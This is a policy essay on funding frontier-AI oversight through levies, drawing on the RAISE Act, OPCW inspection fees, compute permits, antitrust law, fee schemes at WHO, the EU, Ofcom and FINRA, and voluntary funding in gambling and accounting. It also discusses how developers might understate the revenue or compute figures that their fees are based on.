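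Developers may also move to avoid the charge, and whether that works depends more on what the charge applies to than on its size. A New York charge on chips located in the state would give companies a reason to build their data centres in New Jersey. Moving wouldn't help them avoid a charge on offering frontier models to New Yorkers, and giving up that market would cost far more than paying. New York's RAISE Act also covers models that are developed elsewhere but deployed in the state, so companies can't escape it just by moving an office. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, wants a European levy on AI companies to fund culture. Foreign companies would have to pay it too, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*.

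A charge of 0.1 per cent of revenue is unlikely to drive anyone out by itself, but ten such charges from ten states might cause more resentment, especially if they funded ten offices to review the same incident reports. The states might also charge different companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York's act and California's SB 53 place duties only on model developers, while an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, also covered compute providers and auditors. If one state charged developers and another charged cloud companies, a developer that rented its chips could pay once directly and again through higher rental prices.

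### Charging whoever makes inspection necessary

The best-known rule for charging the party under inspection is the possessor-pays principle in the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that bans chemical weapons and requires their destruction. Under Article IV, a state that has these weapons must pay for destroying them and for the inspections that verify their storage and destruction, unless the treaty's Executive Council decides otherwise. States without chemical weapons pay nothing towards those inspections, which is reasonable because they didn't create the need for them.

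The AI equivalent would be to make the owner of a large cluster pay for inspections of it. An owner that had to pay would consider the cost of oversight when deciding how many sites to build and how easy they should be to inspect. The owner could object that owning chips, unlike owning nerve gas, is lawful and useful. That argument for sharing the cost has some force, but the inspection would still be needed only because the cluster exists.

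The treaty's early years suggest that the bigger problem is working out what the possessor owes. *From Paper to Reality* (Kelle 2007) describes how states argued for more than a year about what counted as an inspector's salary. The large possessors, the United States and Russia, wanted to reimburse as little as possible. Some members feared that Russia would refuse to pay salaries and cover only operational costs such as travel. The compromise set an inspector's daily rate at 1/365 of the annual base salary, although inspectors work fewer than 365 days a year. If an inspector earned $80,000 and worked 220 days, the possessor would pay $219 for a day that cost $364.

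The negotiators also had to decide who would pay for planning inspections and writing reports. The possessor would pay for this work as ten extra inspector-days per inspection at storage and production sites, and eight at destruction sites. All the member states had to pay for whatever the possessors didn't, through the regular budget. Kelle adds that the sums were almost negligible compared with the cost of destroying the weapons. That makes the length of the argument more discouraging for AI, where the sums could also be small compared with the payers' other spending.

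The money then arrived late. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, budgeted for $23.5 million in reimbursements from 1997 to 2001 but invoiced only $15.1 million, according to *Chemical Weapons* (2002), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. By the end of 1998 it had collected $230,000. The number of inspections depended on the possessors' own plans for destroying weapons, which the US State Department said had overstated activity by 30 per cent or more. Some invoices contained mistakes, and possessors withheld payment until the OPCW corrected them. The United States and Russia often took several years to pay because they had trouble finding the money in their budgets.

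Late reimbursements, unpaid dues and rising staff costs left the organisation short of money, and it carried out only 200 of the 293 inspections it had planned for 2001. AI companies could pay faster because they don't need a vote in Congress to pay a bill. An inspectorate could also avoid the argument about salaries by publishing a price per visit and collecting it in advance.

Possessors now pay for very little of the OPCW's work. In its budget for 2026, the OPCW (2025) expects about €248,000 from them, or 0.3 per cent of its spending, against €80 million from all member states. Their payments fell as they destroyed their weapons, but the organisation still has to inspect the chemical industry and maintain its staff. The member states divide that cost using the United Nations scale of assessments, adjusted for differences in membership, as a separate OPCW decision (2025) explains. The UN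 scale depends mainly on how rich each country is. The treaty therefore charges some visits to whoever makes them necessary and everything else according to ability to pay. A similar split would suit AI, because it is obvious who causes the cost of visiting a data centre but not who causes the cost of keeping an inspectorate ready.

### Too much money or too little

Under New York's uncapped charge, the overseer can pass on all its costs, so it has little reason to save money. A fixed-rate levy has a different weakness. If the industry's revenue tripled, so would the overseer's income, whether or not there was three times as much to oversee.

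The OPCW has shown signs of both overspending and underfunding. In 1999 it regraded and upgraded its staff, and the GAO found that its 2002 budget underestimated the increase in staff costs by about $1.8 million. More recently, members have kept spending down. India praised efforts to hold the 2026–27 budget to "zero nominal growth" (no increase, even for inflation), but regretted that only 210 industry inspections were planned for 2026. In a later statement, India (2025) noted that the OPCW had carried out 241 a year until a few years earlier, and thought it could still have afforded that many within the budget limit.

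The states that fund the OPCW also vote on its budget, which probably explains why the budget is restrained. Giving AI developers the same vote would protect them from waste, but it would also let them underfund the people who check their work. It would be safer for a legislature to approve a capped, published budget, and for any surplus to reduce the next year's bills. Even a compulsory charge doesn't guarantee income. When the OPCW adopted its latest budget, thirty-two states were behind on their dues.

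### Selling permits to train

A government could also raise the money by selling permission to use large amounts of compute. Christoph proposes a system modelled on the European Union's carbon market. A regulator would limit the total compute available for high-stakes training runs, and developers would buy tradable permits at auction. An independent evaluation would set a multiplier for each developer, so that those with better safeguards needed fewer permits for the same run. The revenue could pay for audits and evaluation, particularly in countries with little capacity for either.

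Suppose permits cost $10 million per 10²⁶ operations, and two developers each plan a run of 10²⁷ operations. A careful developer with a multiplier of 0.8 needs eight permits, costing $80 million, while a careless one with a multiplier of 1.5 needs fifteen, costing $150 million. The careless developer would save $70 million by improving its safeguards to match, a much stronger incentive than a slightly smaller share of a regulator's expenses. Permits would also still reward caution if every developer became more careful, unlike shares of a fixed total.

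Permits are a less dependable source of funding. The two developers in this example together pay $230 million, but if the permit price fell to $1 million they would pay $23 million, less than half the testing centre's fixed costs. A minimum price or a reserve fund would help. Christoph recalls that the EU handed out too many carbon permits at first and the price crashed. Regulators later tightened the carbon cap, and Christoph says that emissions covered by the scheme have fallen by roughly 47 per cent.

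A cap on compute is also a much bigger intervention than charging developers for testing, because the government has to decide how much frontier training should happen, which is a separate question from who should pay for oversight. A rich developer might buy extra permits to keep them from rivals, unless the rules limited how many one company could hold. An auction also shows how much each developer values compute, not how much it values shared safety work, so it doesn't solve the problem of untruthful reports. Permits make sense if a government already wants to limit training, and the revenue is then a useful extra.

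### The cartel charge and the law

Competitors tend to get suspicious when a few large companies agree on how an industry should pay for safety. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails, but sees the dispute as being about who writes them and whose interests they protect.

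Cost-sharing alone would be of little use to a cartel. Cartels profit by raising prices or restricting supply, and dividing $100 million among companies with $100 billion in revenue does little of either. The power to decide which models pass is worth much more. *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model clears it. The sharing rule would hurt competitors mainly if the founders chose a flat fee that a smaller rival could barely afford, or refused the rival access to tests it must pass to sell its products.

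American competition law does expose the companies to legal risk. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law against anticompetitive agreements, applies only if there is an agreement. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, restrict output or divide up markets without hearing any justification for them. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

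A court would probably judge an agreement to share the cost of a testing centre under the rule of reason. If the companies agreed to add a 1 per cent safety surcharge to their prices, a court could treat it as price fixing, even if they spent the money well. Felstead gives a similar example, in which developers promise not to undercut each other so that they can all afford safety research. An agreement to pause development is also risky, because a court could see it as restricting output.

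Felstead also notes that companies don't break competition law by pausing development when the law requires it. The same reasoning should protect a developer that pays a share set by statute, so compulsory shares carry less competition-law risk than a formula that rivals negotiate among themselves. This protection wouldn't cover any side deals developers made about prices.

In December 2024, federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on when competitors could work together and, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, had not replaced them by July 2026. One proposal would protect research collaborations whose members have no more than 25 per cent of the market. A group that included Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly be over that limit.

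Congress could grant an exemption. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, a bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July would create a narrow one for laboratories that share information about threats. The bill might not protect a common fund, because members of a fund would be sharing costs. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

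Private plaintiffs, as well as the government, can sue. OpEdNews reports that on 18 September four paying subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company, alleging that the companies had colluded to slow AI development. As reported, the suit is not about sharing safety costs, but it will make company lawyers nervous about any joint project.

Even a lawful cost-sharing scheme has to handle sensitive figures. Dividing a bill by training compute requires someone to know how much each developer used, and a rival could learn a lot about a company's plans from that number. Felstead lists the exchange of such information among the main antitrust risks of working together. The developers should therefore send their figures to a regulator or an independent accountant, who would tell each company only what it owed.

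## What happens when a compulsory share depends on figures the payers report?

A developer that supplies the figures used to calculate a compulsory levy keeps some influence over its bill. The World Health Organization (WHO), the European Union, the British communications regulator Ofcom and the American brokerage regulator FINRA all divide costs among companies and rely on those companies for at least some of the figures.

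### When cheating costs more than it saves

Suppose a developer understates its revenue and so evades $1 million of its fee. If the regulator finds out, the developer has to pay the $1 million after all, plus a penalty of m times that amount. If the chance of discovery is p, cheating saves $1 million now and costs p(1 + m) million dollars on average later. Honesty pays when

p(1 + m) ≥ 1

The penalty has to be nine times the evaded fee if the chance of discovery is one in ten, but only equal to the fee if the chance is one in two. The required multiple is the same for small and large evasions.

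Charging interest on the missing money does little to deter understatement. At 6 per cent for a year, the penalty m is 0.06 of the missing money, so understating saves money unless the regulator catches at least 94 per cent of cheats. New York's RAISE Act may not do much better, because its clause on unpaid shares is ambiguous. If the clause only lets the state recover the debt, m is zero, and understating saves money unless discovery is certain. If it doubles the debt, m is 1, and the state would have to catch at least half of all understatements.

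Penalties of nine times the fee would be hard to defend in court, especially against a company that made an honest mistake. Checking past years achieves the same result with smaller penalties. Suppose a regulator audits a random tenth of payers each year, and each audit covers the previous five years. The chance that any one year's figure is never audited is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so p, the chance that it is audited, rises to 41 per cent and the necessary penalty falls to about 1.4 times the fee.

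A false figure can also damage a company's reputation or put an executive in legal trouble, so companies may be more honest than the formula implies. But the formula assumes that an understatement is clearly wrong, and many won't be. A company that classes part of its revenue as unrelated to AI may have a reasonable argument. If the regulator disagrees, it will probably just ask for the difference, and the company will have lost nothing by trying. I expect AI regulators to lose more money to interpretations that favor the company than to outright lies.

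### When rivals pick up the bill

When a developer understates its revenue, who loses money depends on how the charge works. Suppose A, the largest of the four developers that shared a testing facility, reports revenue of $40 billion instead of $50 billion. Under a flat levy of 0.1 per cent, A saves $10 million and the overseer loses that amount. If the four must cover a fixed budget of $100 million, the overseer loses nothing and the other three developers pay what A avoids.

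| Developer | True revenue ($bn) | Bill if all are honest ($m) | Bill if A reports $40bn ($m) | Bill if all report four-fifths ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 44.4 | 50 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 33.3 | 30 |
| C | 15 | 15 | 16.7 | 15 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5.6 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A now saves only $5.6 million, because its false report raises the rate for everyone, including itself. B pays $3.3 million more, enough to hire a forensic accountant, so it has a reason to watch A. Rivals have much less reason to watch D, because if D understated its revenue by a fifth, it would save almost $1 million and B would pay only $0.3 million more.

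B probably can't see what A reported, because competition law discourages rivals from exchanging such figures. A regulator could publish the names of those who pay, which would let B notice a missing company but not an understated revenue. B may also have understated its own revenue. If every developer reports four-fifths of its revenue, as in the last column, all the bills are still correct and nobody has grounds for complaint. When the budget is fixed, it therefore matters more that the figures are comparable than that they are exact.

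### A questionnaire without fines

WHO coordinates a network of laboratories that track influenza viruses, and companies use the network's virus samples and data to make vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. Under a framework that WHO's member states adopted in 2011, these companies pay a total of $28 million a year toward preparations for the next pandemic, according to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*.

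WHO relies on companies to report whether they owe a contribution. Every year it sends a questionnaire to existing contributors, to companies and institutions that do influenza research, and to everyone on record as having received virus materials through the framework. WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution Questionnaire 2026* (2026) defines a contributor as a manufacturer that has used the network in the past 15 years, so a company cannot escape the charge by avoiding the network for a year or two.

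A company that denied using the network might still avoid paying. WHO has a database that traces virus samples, so it could catch a company that had received one. But a company also counts as a user if it uses the network's information, such as genetic sequences, which is much harder to trace. An AI regulator would have a similar problem if it charged developers for using a shared incident database that anyone could read.

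How much each company owed was unclear from the start. Intellectual Property Watch's *At WHO pharma suggests payment plan for influenza virus use* (2012) reports that manufacturers suggested dividing the payments based on their sales in the last pandemic, their seasonal sales and their pre-pandemic sales. Campaign groups asked to see the proposal. Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO plan for pandemic flu proceeds with questions* (2013) reports that a few months later Margaret Chan, then head of WHO, said that the industry wanted to start paying at once and work out the method later, and that she had been advised to accept.

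WHO now says that the amounts reflect "transparency and equity" and each manufacturer's "nature and capacities", but a company can't calculate its bill from these terms. Starting without a settled method brought in money sooner. It also let the payers help design the formula after they knew roughly what it would cost them.

WHO can't fine a company that pays late. By 2017 it had said that some payments were late, and member states were debating a text on the need for timely and adequate contributions, according to Health Policy Watch's *New draft decision seeks deepen analysis pandemic flu framework*. Even so, the scheme has lasted more than a decade, which suggests that well-known companies will often pay modest sums without much threat of punishment.

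### Measuring the payers from outside

The EU has tried to avoid relying on the payers for the most important figure. The European Commission supervises online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU under the Digital Services Act, and charges their owners for the cost. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023), it estimates its costs for the coming year and divides them among the services according to their average monthly users in the EU, with an adjustment for services it supervised for only part of the year.

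No company pays more than 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income, or profit. The remaining companies cover the shortfall in proportion to their basic fees. If the cap cut A's bill from $50 million to $20 million in the earlier example, B would pay another $18 million, C $9 million and D $3 million. A company whose group made a loss would pay nothing. The cap protects companies that can't afford the charge, but it makes profit as important as user numbers, and the Commission takes the profit figure from the companies' financial statements. The cap would also be a poor fit for frontier AI, where a developer can make a loss while spending billions on new models.

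For its 2023 fees, the Commission relied mainly on user estimates from two data companies, SensorTower and Similarweb, and didn't use the platforms' own counts. The platforms had counted users in different ways and with varying precision, and some had claimed confidentiality. The Commission said it couldn't compare their figures reliably in the time it had.

TikTok sued, arguing that the Commission should have used the user numbers that platforms reported and asked for more information where these were incomplete. The General Court of the European Union rejected that argument in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025). It held that the Commission could use one method for everyone, because each service's share of the bill depended on its user count relative to the others. The Commission could also choose outside data over the platforms' own.

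The Commission lost the case anyway, because it had attached its counting method to the individual fee decisions. The judges held that the method was an essential part of the fee and belonged in a delegated act, a type of EU regulation that requires consultation with national experts and lets the European Parliament and the member states' governments object. They therefore annulled TikTok's fee decision, and Meta won a parallel case over Facebook and Instagram the same day.

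Neither company got its money back. The General Court of the European Union found no error in the duty to pay and worried that immediate refunds could leave the Commission unable to do its work. It therefore kept the annulled decisions in force until the Commission replaced them, for up to 12 months after the judgments became final. The Commission's appeal, filed on 20 November 2025 according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*, has postponed that deadline.

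By March 2026 there were eleven court cases over the fees, including challenges from Google, Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Brandstätter (2026) reported in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* that the EU still had no clear way of counting users in August. Smaller services couldn't be sure whether they had reached the 45 million users that would bring them under the Commission's supervision.

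The European Commission charged €54.8 million in 2025 to cover its 2026 costs, and every company still paid by the deadline, including those that were suing. The Commission had also collected €15.7 million more than it needed for 2025, partly because it hired staff later than planned, and will count this surplus towards its 2027 costs. Meta expected a bill of about €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025), which may be enough to justify a lawsuit but not a refusal to pay.

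Before it sends its first bills, New York's office still has to choose a base for its "pro rata" shares and decide how to measure it. If it put those choices in an invoice or an informal notice, a developer could challenge the procedure even if the measurement was sound. A formal rule, made with public comment, would take longer but be safer. The law should also specify what happens to payments already made if a court strikes down the method.

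### One revenue figure for fees and fines

Ofcom still lets companies report their own figures but asks for evidence. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, it charges large social media, search and pornography companies for the cost of regulating them. A company has to pay if it earns at least £250 million worldwide from the regulated parts of its services (its "qualifying worldwide revenue"), unless less than £10 million of its revenue comes from British users.

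Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025) explains that every payer is charged the same percentage, which is the regulator's cost divided by the total revenue that the payers declare. Ofcom therefore can't announce the rate until it has processed all the declarations. It expected a rate between 0.02 and 0.03 per cent, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. At those rates, a company at the threshold would owe between £50,000 and £75,000. If Ofcom collects too much or too little, it adjusts the next year's fees.

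A senior manager has to declare that the evidence is accurate and complete. Ofcom also expects a spreadsheet, an explanation of the main assumptions, and a reconciliation with the company's financial statements. The hardest part is apportionment, which means dividing revenue between activities that count and those that don't. A company may use any method that is "just and reasonable", such as one based on page views or the time users spend on each part of the service.

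Ofcom has a useful test for doubtful revenue. If a company wouldn't have earned the revenue without the regulated service, at least part of it should probably count. An AI regulator could use the same test for a company that sells a word processor with a chatbot inside. Revenue from subscriptions that customers bought for the chatbot would count, though the company would still have to estimate how many of those there were.

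More than 40 providers declared themselves liable for the first year. Ofcom had to send some of them formal requests for more information because they hadn't given enough detail about their services or enough evidence for their revenue, and hadn't explained why they had departed from the guidance. Ofcom issued its invoices in October 2026, about a month later than planned. That isn't bad for a first attempt, but it required a large regulator with experience of charging other industries.

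Meta has challenged Ofcom in court over the definition of revenue. *Meta challenges UK media regulator over fees, fines* (News, 2026) reports that Meta wants fees and penalties to reflect the services regulated in each country, and that it complains a handful of companies would bear most of Ofcom's costs. Ofcom replied that it had "struck a careful balance", according to *Meta challenges Ofcom's online safety fine maths in UK court* (Stanciuc, 2026). The High Court heard the case in October and had not ruled by the end of that month.

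Meta is probably more concerned about fines than about the fee. The same revenue figure also sets the maximum fine for breaking the safety rules, which is 10 per cent of qualifying worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Biometric Update's *Meta challenges UK Online Safety Act fines tied to global revenue* quotes an estimate that Meta's fee would be a few tens of millions of pounds a year, while its maximum fine could be around $16 billion. If Ofcom finds several companies in a group jointly liable, the maximum depends on the whole group's revenue, including revenue from unregulated services (House of Lords debate, Parallel Parliament, 2025).

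Using the same figure to set both the fee and fines saves paperwork, but it gives companies a reason to dispute that figure, because billions of dollars in fines could depend on it as well as the much smaller fee. The RAISE Act avoids this because its fines are fixed sums. A state that later switched to fines based on revenue would be better off defining that revenue separately.

Ofcom won a related case on 30 October, when the High Court rejected a challenge by Meta, TikTok and X to its demands for data on content moderation, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*. The companies had said the demands were too burdensome. The Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026) explains that the court wanted evidence of what the demands added to the companies' existing compliance costs. The court also left Ofcom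 to decide what information it needed, provided the decision was rational. The case wasn't about revenue, but a regulator with strong powers to demand information is more likely to discover an understatement, so it can deter understatement with a smaller penalty.

### Figures that firms already file

FINRA's fees bring in more than $1 billion a year. Its members pay a percentage of their gross revenue, at rates that vary by revenue band, plus charges based on their registered staff and trading. The revenue figures come from financial reports that brokerage firms have to file anyway, and an outside accountant audits their annual accounts.

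Regulators also use those reports to check that a firm has enough capital to stay in business, so a firm that hid income to reduce its FINRA fee would look financially weaker to the people who can shut it down. FINRA benefits from this second use of the figures because it discourages firms from underreporting. At Ofcom, the second use adds to the incentive to underreport, since a lower revenue figure reduces both the fee and the maximum fine.

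FINRA can suspend a firm or cancel its membership for not paying, and it has done so. Because most brokerage firms have to be members, the penalty can cost a firm far more than nine times the fee. New York's ban on operating without paying the required share could have a similar effect on frontier developers if the state were willing to enforce it.

### How to make a training run look small

Revenue is at least covered by accounting standards. Compute is easy to measure in principle, but developers can disagree about which computing to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) describes several ways a developer could omit most of the computing used to develop a model.

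A developer could count only the final training run and ignore the versions it abandoned. It could leave out the computing it used to create or clean its data. It could also train a large "teacher" model, use that model's answers to train a smaller one (a technique called distillation), and report only the smaller model's training.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to train. Casper and colleagues point out that this didn't include the cost of R1, a more powerful model that DeepSeek used to help train V3. DeepSeek had said that the figure also left out its earlier research and experiments, which could easily have cost more than the final run. A levy based on the reported figure would have missed much of the spending, even though the figure wasn't false.

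Suppose developer A uses 10²⁷ operations to develop a model. The table compares a narrow count, which includes only the final run, with a count that follows the principles Casper and colleagues propose.

| A's use of compute | Operations (10²⁶) | Narrow count | Casper and colleagues' count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Abandoned versions | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Teacher model and generated data | 3 | 0 | 3 |
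| Work done only for safety | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 9 |

If A's rivals report a combined 9 × 10²⁶ operations on the fuller count, A should pay $50 million of a $100 million bill. If A alone uses the narrow count, it pays $31 million, and every figure in its report could still be accurate.

In 2025 Casper and colleagues knew of only one published guide to this kind of accounting, from the developers' own Frontier Model Forum. The guide recommended counting only end-to-end training and leaving out discarded versions. Casper and colleagues regard these omissions as loopholes and want developers to count all the computing and technical spending that went into a model, with two main exemptions.

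One exemption covers open models and data that a developer gets free from others, because their production cost may be unknown. A developer could abuse this by publishing its own half-finished model and then building on it without counting what it cost. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count anything the developer itself released in, say, the six months before development began.

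The other exemption covers work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing images of child abuse from training data or testing whether a model threatens national security. The developer would have to show in an auditable report that the work didn't also make the model more capable. In the example, relabelling another 10²⁶ operations as safety work would save A about $2.9 million.

Under the remaining principles, developers could use reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't available, but they would have to itemise and justify them. Regulators would update the standards regularly. They would also set separate thresholds for cost and compute, because a developer can trade one for the other. For example, a developer can save money by generating data with a model, which takes a lot of computing, instead of paying people to write it, which takes none.

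A developer could also lower its levy by replacing some of its compute with other inputs, but basing the levy on both compute and spending would limit the saving. Suppose developer A buys human-written data and uses less compute, which cuts its share of the industry's compute from 50 to 40 per cent but raises its share of spending from 50 to 55 per cent. If the levy were based on compute alone, A's bill would fall by a fifth. If compute and spending counted equally, its share of the total bill would fall only from 50 to 47.5 per cent.

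Casper and colleagues wrote these principles for thresholds, and a levy needs more accurate figures than a threshold does. A developer that has used fifty times the threshold gains nothing by hiding a fifth of its compute, because the same rules still apply. Under proportional shares, every hidden operation saves the developer money. Their definition of development also leaves out human labour and hardware purchases, two of an AI company's biggest expenses. Leaving these out may be sensible for judging how capable a model is, but it produces a cost figure that an auditor can't easily match to the company's accounts.

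### What outsiders could confirm

Audited accounts are the best check on total revenue. A company that wants to impress investors has little reason to understate its sales to them, so a regulator that requires the same figure is somewhat protected against underreporting. The accounts are less helpful for separating AI revenue from the rest. Auditors can confirm the total revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, but someone still has to decide how much of Google's advertising revenue depends on AI.

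Cloud companies know how many chips a developer rented and for how long, so a regulator could use their invoices to catch a developer that reported far less computing than it had paid for. The invoices wouldn't necessarily show whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. Some cloud companies also build frontier models or own stakes in the developers that rent from them, so a regulator shouldn't assume they are all independent. When a developer buys answers from another company's model, it may not know how much computing went into them, but Casper and colleagues note that the price is easy to audit.

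Chip records can set an upper limit. Suppose they show that a developer has 100,000 Nvidia H100s, each able to do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. If the chips run for 100 days and achieve 40 per cent of their maximum speed, they perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations

A developer that reports 10²⁶ operations of training would have to explain what the chips were doing for the other 70 per cent of the time. It might have a good answer, such as serving customers, but Belfield's cryptographic puzzles couldn't confirm that. An auditor would need the developer's job records, which the developer controls. Chip sales records would also miss chips that a company designs for its own use, as Google does, unless the regulator got separate figures from the factories that make them.

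A frontier AI regulator would have very few payers, so unlike most tax authorities, it could audit all of them every year. If there were six developers and each audit cost $1 million, the audits would add $6 million to a $100 million programme, and the chance of catching a plain lie would be high enough that a modest penalty would deter it. Auditors would still need written rules on abandoned training runs, safety work and mixed revenue, preferably set before the developers knew which version of the rules would save them the most.

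## What happened when other fields relied on voluntary funding?

British gambling companies, American accounting firms and big users of open-source software have all helped pay for shared work by giving as much as they chose. WHO's member governments do the same on top of their compulsory dues. These voluntary contributions were usually too small or came with too many conditions, and most of these fields have since moved towards compulsory payment. Voluntary funding worked much better in the American nuclear industry, where a regulator and an insurer made it very hard to stop paying.

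### A gift of £7

Until April 2025, British gambling licences required every operator to give money each year to organisations that study, prevent or treat gambling harm. The Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, had no legal power to set the amount, according to the *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024). Some operators paid as little as £1 a year, according to the government's press release *Statutory levy and online slot stake limits to be introduced*. *GambleAware publishes first RET contributions ahead of statutory levy change* (SBC News, 2024) reports that GameBeat Studio gave £7 and a bookmaker gave £10 between April and June 2024.

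The total was also small for years. LabourList's *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026), an opinion piece very critical of the industry, puts it at about £6 million in 2013. Most of the money later went to GambleAware, a charity that paid for treatment, research and public campaigns. GambleAware had a minimum target of £10 million a year and first reached it in 2019/20, according to Racing Post's *Donations to GambleAware surpass £10 million for first time*.

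The four largest operators then promised to raise their donations over four years from 0.25 to 1 per cent of their gross gambling yield (stakes minus winnings paid out). In 2023/24 they gave £46.6 million, or 94 per cent, of the £49.5 million GambleAware received in donations. The rest of the industry gave £2.9 million.

The Gambling Act 2005 already allowed ministers to impose a levy, and in December 2020 the government began a review of the act. Fear of a levy probably explains some of the increase. It doesn't explain why the smaller operators gave so little, unless they expected the big four to give enough to satisfy the government.

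Ministers were dissatisfied with voluntary funding because they thought many gambling operators were paying less than their fair share, and because some intended recipients wouldn't take the money. The National Health Service had ended its arrangements with organisations that received funds directly from operators, and some researchers had also refused the funding, according to Parallel Parliament's *Statutory Levy on Gambling Operators* (2023). GambleAware itself had been calling for a compulsory levy since 2017.

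The levy began in April 2025. According to the government's guidance, *Statutory gambling levy*, online operators pay 1.1 per cent of the previous year's yield, land-based casinos and betting shops 0.5 per cent, bingo halls 0.2 per cent and pool betting companies 0.1 per cent. The rates take account of both the harm associated with each kind of gambling and the higher running costs of premises, so operators are charged partly for the costs they cause and partly by their ability to pay. The government had first proposed to exempt operators with yields below £500,000, but it exempted only those that would owe £10 or less, which for an online operator means a yield of up to about £900.

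An operator that doesn't pay the statutory gambling levy can lose its licence, according to Public Gaming's *First statutory gambling levy invoices to be issued by UKGC this September*. Murray (2025) told Parliament that the levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, more than the £90–100 million the government had forecast. About 83 per cent came from online licence holders.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much free-riding there had been. If 1 per cent of the big four's yield was about £50 million, a 1.1 per cent levy would take about £55 million from them, or less if some of their business was in betting shops. More than half of the £120 million therefore probably came from other companies. Those companies had been giving about £10 million a year, by the industry's own count in PoliticsHome's *BGC members donate record £172.5 million*.

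The change also did some damage, because operators began to give less once a levy was on its way. GambleAware received £4.6 million between July and September 2024, down from £6.1 million a year earlier (GambleAware, 2024). Its total income fell from £86.5 million in 2023/24 to £29.7 million in 2024/25 (SBC News, *OHID reveals first recipients of £25m gambling harm prevention grants*, 2026), though part of that drop came from smaller settlements with operators that had broken the rules. GamCare, which runs the national helpline, built up a £16 million reserve to protect its frontline services during the change (SBC News, *GamCare banks £16m buffer to protect frontline services under levy transition*, 2026).

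AI developers might also cut their gifts if a government announced a levy a year or two in advance. A government could discourage this by counting any gifts made after the announcement towards the first bill. It would also have to reassure companies that had already been generous, because a developer that expects this year's gift to become next year's minimum has a good reason to keep it small. An early design for the gambling levy put the four largest operators in their own category. Critics said this could penalise them for having chosen to give more, and ministers dropped the category.

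Public bodies now decide how to spend the levy. Half goes to treatment, 30 per cent to prevention and 20 per cent to research. The health department's first prevention grants for England, worth £25.4 million, included £4 million for GamCare and £3 million for YGAM, an education charity. The department turned down some established charities, including EPIC Restart Foundation, which had received £454,000 from GambleAware in its last full year. GambleAware closed on 31 March 2026.

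LabourList complains that the department rejected newer, independent charities on unclear grounds while approving those with healthy reserves from years of industry money. The department has since added seven groups, on 6 November, bringing the total to 40 (Tupikova, 2026, *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*). So the levy has solved the problem of getting operators to pay, and the arguments are now about who receives the money. It's too early to know whether it has reduced gambling harm, and the first formal review may not come until 2030.

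### Accounting rules after Enron

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the accounting rules that American companies follow. The rules help anyone who wants to compare companies, including investors who have never given the board money. After its creation in 1973, the board relied on sales of its publications and on gifts to its parent foundation from accounting firms, companies and the financial industry.

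This arrangement kept the board open for almost thirty years. After accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom, Congress used the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to replace the donations with a compulsory fee on publicly traded companies. Congress worried less about the amount of money than about a standard-setter having to ask for donations from the companies that used its standards.

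Unlike New York's RAISE Act, Sarbanes-Oxley says what the shares are in proportion to. Each company's fee is

T × Mᵢ / M

where T is the total to be raised, Mᵢ is the average monthly market value of the company's shares over the previous year, and M is the sum of those values for all the companies that pay. If the board needed $30 million, a company that made up 1 per cent of the total market value would pay $300,000. Very small companies pay nothing. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, reviews the amount each year.

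Market value has a big advantage as an assessment base, because stock exchanges publish share prices and no company wants to make its shares look less valuable. It would suit AI developers less well, because a private developer has no daily share price and Google's parent company would pay mostly for the value of its advertising business.

The fee also made it easier to give the standards away. While the board's parent foundation depended on selling publications, it had a reason to keep its best ones behind a paywall. In 2023, it made the full searchable edition of the standards free online. A testing body that depended on selling its methods would have the same reason to restrict access, and the developers least able to pay might be those that most needed the methods.

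The foundation also runs the Governmental Accounting Standards Board, which writes accounting rules for American states and cities. There was no scandal like Enron in state and local government accounting, and Sarbanes-Oxley did not change that board's funding. The board relied on sales and voluntary payments until the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, allowed a compulsory fee for it as well. FINRA collects the fee from brokerage firms that trade state and city bonds. The two boards did similar work under the same foundation, so the eight-year gap between their compulsory fees probably had more to do with the timing of scandals than with how much money each needed.

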